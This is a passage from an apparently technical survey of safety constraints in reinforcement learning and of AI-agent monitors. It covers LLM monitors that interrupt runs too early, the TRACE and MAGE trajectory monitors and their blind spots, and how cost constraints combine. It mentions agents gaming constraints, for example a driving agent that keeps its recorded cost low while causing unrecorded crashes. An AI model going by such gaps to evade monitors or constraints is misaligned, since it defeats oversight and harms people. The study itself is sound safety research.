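The models rarely interrupted too late, but on average they stopped nearly half the runs before there was any sign of danger. Some reacted to words such as "transfer" and "knife" more than to the situation. When Sun and colleagues replaced such words with neutral ones, Gemini 2.5 Pro went from interrupting too early to interrupting at the right time in 115 runs. QwQ-32B had interrupted too early almost as often, but it made the same improvement in only 27 runs.

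GPT-4o's lead warrants some caution because GPT-4o also drafted the labels. A second model and human reviewers checked the labels, and the humans agreed with 90.4% of them. Every run in the benchmark contains a hazard, so the results do not show how often these models would interrupt a safe run, though the early interruptions suggest they would do so often. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may have better timing.

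### When the record gets long

A monitor that reads an agent's whole history has more to read as the run goes on, and the important signs may be few and far apart. *TRACE* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier benchmarks in which language models' safety behaviour became less reliable as the context grew, and compares two ways of handling a long record.

MAGE, an earlier system, keeps a fixed-size memory and updates it after every step. Hong and colleagues argue that MAGE may overwrite a weak early sign before a later step shows why it mattered. SafetyDrift avoids this problem because the levels it records for data and tools never decrease, but it can only track categories its designers chose in advance.

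TRACE instead processes the complete record at once. One language model condenses it into 16 vectors (lists of numbers) that the system learns to fill with evidence about safety. A second model uses these vectors and the original record to classify the run as safe or unsafe. On two of three agent benchmarks, TRACE was up to 12.6 percentage points more accurate than the strongest alternative.

Hong and colleagues also tested both systems on LongSafety, a benchmark with contexts of increasing length. MAGE's safety rate fell from 78% to 55% as the context grew, while TRACE's fell only from 79% to 76%. The two were almost equal on short contexts, so testing only those would not have revealed the difference.

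TRACE's advantage depends on having the complete record, which exists only after the run ends. By then the agent may already have sent the email. An operator could rerun TRACE after every step, but it would have to judge incomplete records, and each check would take longer than the last.

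## Combining constraints and what it costs

Each type of constraint allows some harm that another would prevent, so a designer may want to use several at once. Some constraints, however, are only different ways of writing the same limit, so combining them has no added effect.

### Which constraints are equivalent

Wachi and colleagues prove several relations between their seven formulations. Limiting the expected number of steps in unsafe states is the same as limiting the expected total cost when each such step has a cost of 1. An almost-sure limit on the total cost is equivalent to an almost-sure limit on the cost of each step, set to the budget remaining at that step (see the section on budgets). For the joint chance constraint, they give only a conservative approximation, which is the shortcut based on Boole's inequality described earlier.

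They also rewrite a limit on the expected total as a limit on the mean cost of each step, where bₜ is the budget left before step t:

E[cₜ] ≤ E[bₜ] at every step t

The right side depends on the policy. At step 30 it is 0 under Early, which has already used its whole budget, and 25 under Late. Per-step limits fixed in advance could not replace it. The 25 harmful steps can fall anywhere, so limits that permit every policy with a total of 25 would have to allow a cost of 1 at every step, which would also permit harm at all 1,000 steps.

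Some measures do not determine the total cost. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* constrains a survival probability that falls with each violation, and proves that this probability can stay the same while the expected total cost grows without bound. Under Rare, the survival probability cannot fall below 97.5%, however high the cost of the bad episodes.

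### Four combinations

The table applies four combinations to the four schedules. All limits apply to actual costs, not to averages.

| Combination | Spread | Early | Late | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most 1 per step and 25 per episode | passes | passes | passes | fails |
| At most 5 in any 40 steps and 25 per episode | passes | fails | fails | fails |
| At most 1 in the first block of 40 steps, and no block worse than the one before | passes | fails | fails | fails |
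| At most 250,000 over 10,000 episodes | passes | passes | passes | fails about half the time |

When a cap on each step is combined with a limit on the total, the cap prevents any single very harmful step and the limit stops small harms from adding up. An agent needs at least d/ξ steps to use up a total of d under a cap of ξ, which is 50 steps when d = 25 and ξ = 0.5. Those steps can still be consecutive, so the agent can do all its harm at the start or the end. If the limit applies only to the mean total, Rare also passes, although the cap keeps each episode's cost below 1,000ξ.

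In *MDPO*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robot hands with a cap of 1 on the cost of each step and a limit of 35 on the total. Each update first improves the reward, then reduces both kinds of cost while staying close to the improved policy. They prove that the cap makes a limit on the discounted total redundant if the cap is at most 1 − γ times that limit, where γ is the discount factor. With their γ of 0.998 and a limit of 35, the cap would have to be 0.07 or lower.

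In two of the five tasks, they also trained with each constraint alone. Without the cap, the hand had more violations at single steps. Without the limit on the total, it learned more slowly and less steadily. The second result must come from the training method, because removing a constraint cannot lower the best achievable reward. Their measurements could also miss Rare, because they judge the total by its mean and the cap by the 95th percentile of each episode's highest cost. An agent that breaks the cap in only one episode out of 40 would still pass.

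**A total and a window.** Hosseini, Abbasi-Yadkori and Vakili (2026), in *Linear Bandits under Exact Sliding-Window Constraints*, study limits that every block of w consecutive steps must meet. With w = 1 this is a pointwise limit, and with w equal to the length of the episode it is a limit on the whole episode. If the total in any w steps may be at most m, then n consecutive steps fit into n/w windows, rounded up:

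cost of any n consecutive steps ≤ ⌈n/w⌉ × m

With w = 40 and m = 5, the window limit alone allows 25 × 5 = 125 units in a 1,000-step episode, so the total limit of 25 units is still needed. Together, the two limits cap bursts at 5 units and spread 25 units of harm over at least 165 steps. The motor in the earlier example, which fails at 10 units of heat, would peak at about 5.2 units. It would survive any window limit up to m = 11 but fail at m = 12.

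Unlike EMCC's count, the window's count does not reset after a harmless step. But the limit has to apply to actual costs rather than mean costs, because Rare's mean cost in any 40 steps is only 1. The window also has to continue from one episode into the next.

**A trend and a level.** Adding an absolute level to a trend rule stops front-loading, because the first block can no longer contain 25 harmful steps. No later block can exceed the first, so an episode of 25 blocks has at most 25 harmful steps. The level alone would give the same bound if it applied to every block. The trend rule would then add only a ban on harm after a clean block, which may suit a machine that should keep improving after a repair. The combination still allows steady harm at the permitted level, and two consecutive harmful steps if a block boundary falls between them.

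Barrier functions combine level and trend more flexibly by basing the permitted change on the remaining margin. MDPO strengthens the penalty when the cost rises rapidly, before it reaches its limit, but does not waive the penalty for a high cost that is falling.

**A budget that carries over.** Brantley, Dudík and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained episodic reinforcement learning in concave-convex and knapsack settings*, use one budget B for all K episodes of training. Their algorithm limits the expected cost of each episode to slightly less than an equal share:

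(1 − ε) × B/K

The reduction ε leaves room for estimation errors and bad luck. With a total budget B of 250,000, K = 10,000 episodes and ε = 10%, the limit is 22.5 per episode. The algorithm can also skip an episode by doing nothing. Brantley and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the total stays within B, provided that B is large enough. The loss of reward per episode shrinks as training goes on if B grows at least roughly in proportion to √K.

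The agent can still use up the budget early, as it can with any budget shared across episodes, here on 250 episodes with 1,000 units of wear each. Adding a limit of 100 per episode would prevent these disasters while still allowing the delivery route described earlier, which needs 40 units and is ruled out by a limit of 25.

The budget also covers only training. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that the final policy in such models need not satisfy any constraint. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does limit cost during deployment, but only the expected cost averaged over K episodes, so low-cost episodes can offset high-cost ones.

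### A shield that rations the budget

Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, converts a total into changing limits on single steps. The method, the Constraint Projection Safety Shield, divides the remaining budget by the number of steps left in an episode of T steps:

τₜ = g × bₜ/(T − t)

The factor g is at most 1 and falls when traffic is dense or changes quickly. If the predicted cost of the agent's action exceeds τₜ, the shield substitutes an action with lower predicted risk. Each limit is at most the remaining budget, so the total cost stays within the budget as long as the predictions are correct and a permitted action always exists.

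If g stays at 1, the limit τₜ never falls while the agent obeys it, although Tomashevskiy describes the shield as becoming stricter as the budget runs down. An agent that uses exactly its share leaves the same share for each remaining step, and one that uses less leaves more. With a budget of 25 over 1,000 steps, the limit starts at 0.025 and blocks any step with a cost of 1 until step 975, when it reaches 25/25 = 1. The shield therefore blocks Spread and Early but permits Late. A fixed ceiling on τₜ would close this loophole.

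Tomashevskiy tested the same trained policy with and without the shield in four simulated driving tasks, each with four levels of change in traffic. The cost measured how close the car came to other vehicles or, on the racetrack, to the edge of the road.

| Task | Collision rate without shield | Collision rate with shield |
|---|---|---|
| Merging | 0.1119 | 0.0120 |
| Highway | 0.0855 | 0.0051 |
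| Intersection | 0.0450 | 0.0073 |
| Racetrack | 0.0863 | 0.0032 |
| Average | 0.0822 | 0.0069 |

The average fell by 91.6%, but in the most changeable merging traffic the rate fell only from 0.0254 to 0.0198. The experiments did not include a shield with a fixed limit, so they do not show whether rationing the budget works better than filtering out risky actions.

Tomashevskiy reports no measured rewards, only an upper bound on the loss:

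loss of discounted reward ≤ ηΔ/(1 − γ)

Here η is the highest probability that the shield intervenes at a step, and Δ is the most that one intervention can reduce the reward. If η is 10%, Δ is 1 and γ is 0.99, the bound is 10, compared with a maximum total discounted reward of 100 if each step earns at most 1. The proof compares the rewards of two actions in the same state, so it leaves out later effects. For example, a car that brakes at the wrong moment may miss its gap in the traffic and lose reward for many steps.

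### Lower reward and impossible demands

How much a constraint reduces reward depends on how often it changes what the agent would do. Hosseini and colleagues tested limits on how often a video recommender could show any one category within a window. Over 5,000 rounds, an unconstrained algorithm earned an average of 0.498 per round and broke the limit about 4,240 times. An algorithm that always obeyed the limit earned 0.488, or 2% less. A Lagrangian method also earned 0.488 but still broke the limit about 4,160 times.

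*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) reports a similar trade-off in a train-control task. Cutting the safety budget from 0.1 to 0.001 lowered the average return from 10.2 to 9.4 and crashes during training from 124 to 0.3. In another train task, even a cut from 1 to 10⁻⁸ had no clear effect on the return, and there were no crashes at any setting.

Two constraints can also be impossible to meet together even if the agent could meet either one alone. Suppose a car has to brake at 6 m/s² to keep a safe distance, but a limit that protects its passengers allows only 4 m/s². In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (2026), Tomashevskiy combines the rationed budget with a constraint that adapts to current and predicted traffic and another that becomes stricter when conditions may change faster than the agent can adapt. The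 guarantee holds only if at least one action meets all three constraints, and each added constraint makes that less likely.

*Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) looks for dead ends in advance by calculating whether the remaining budget is enough to finish safely, and removes actions that would leave too little. With several constraints, checking each one separately is not enough, because the only action that satisfies one may violate another.

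### More to estimate and more to justify

Every added constraint gives the agent more to learn. MDPO trains three networks to predict future reward, total cost and increases in the highest cost so far. It also adjusts two penalties, each with its own starting value, adjustment speed and ceiling. A window limit can also require a lot of memory. If at most 5 of any 40 consecutive steps may be harmful, the last 39 steps can follow about 668,000 permitted patterns. In the more general setting of Hosseini and colleagues, the number of histories can grow exponentially with the window's length. With 10 actions, a window of 5 steps has 10,000 possible histories and a window of 10 has a billion.

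Researchers disagree about whether limits on single steps are harder to handle than limits on totals. Wachi and colleagues consider them easier, both in theory and in practice. Kushwaha and colleagues call them significantly harder, because the agent has to stay safe at every step whatever happens by chance. Both views are defensible, since it is simple to check one action against a known limit but harder to learn to avoid states where every action would break it.

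The designer also has to justify more numbers. For a total with a window, these are the total, the window's length and the window's limit. The motor's cooling rate and failure temperature determine its window's limit, but many harms have no such physical threshold. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) infers both the cost function and the limit from preferences. This makes the limit less arbitrary, but the designer still has to decide whose preferences should count.

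### A better cost instead of a better sum

A better cost signal may make some of this complexity unnecessary. If the motor has a thermometer, a pointwise limit on its temperature prevents overheating directly, without a window. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints* (2024) argues that a sum of step-by-step costs may fail to capture harm when the description of the state is incomplete. It proposes a model, trained on labelled stretches of behaviour, that predicts whether a whole trajectory is safe. MDPO's experiments also replaced a cost of 0 or 1 with one that rises with the severity of the violation. All the methods compared used the new cost, so the results do not show how much it helped.

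This view is persuasive for harm within an episode, because a cost can take account of anything the agent has already done. It is less persuasive for harm that varies by chance between episodes. Suppose the designer sets each episode's cost to the square of its total. An episode with a total of 25 then has a cost of 625, and one with a total of 1,000 has a cost of 1,000,000. A limit of 625 on the mean cost allows one episode in 1,600 to reach a total of 1,000, instead of one in 40, but episodes with no harm still offset it.

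Improving the cost function is also the only remedy for harm that the current one does not record. Such harm adds zero at every step, so its maximum, sum, average and rate of change are all zero, and it passes every constraint and every combination of them. Stricter limits on recorded harm can even make unrecorded harm more attractive to the agent. For example, if a driving agent's cost depends only on its own distance from other cars, it could keep that cost low by braking abruptly, even if the drivers behind it then swerve into one another.
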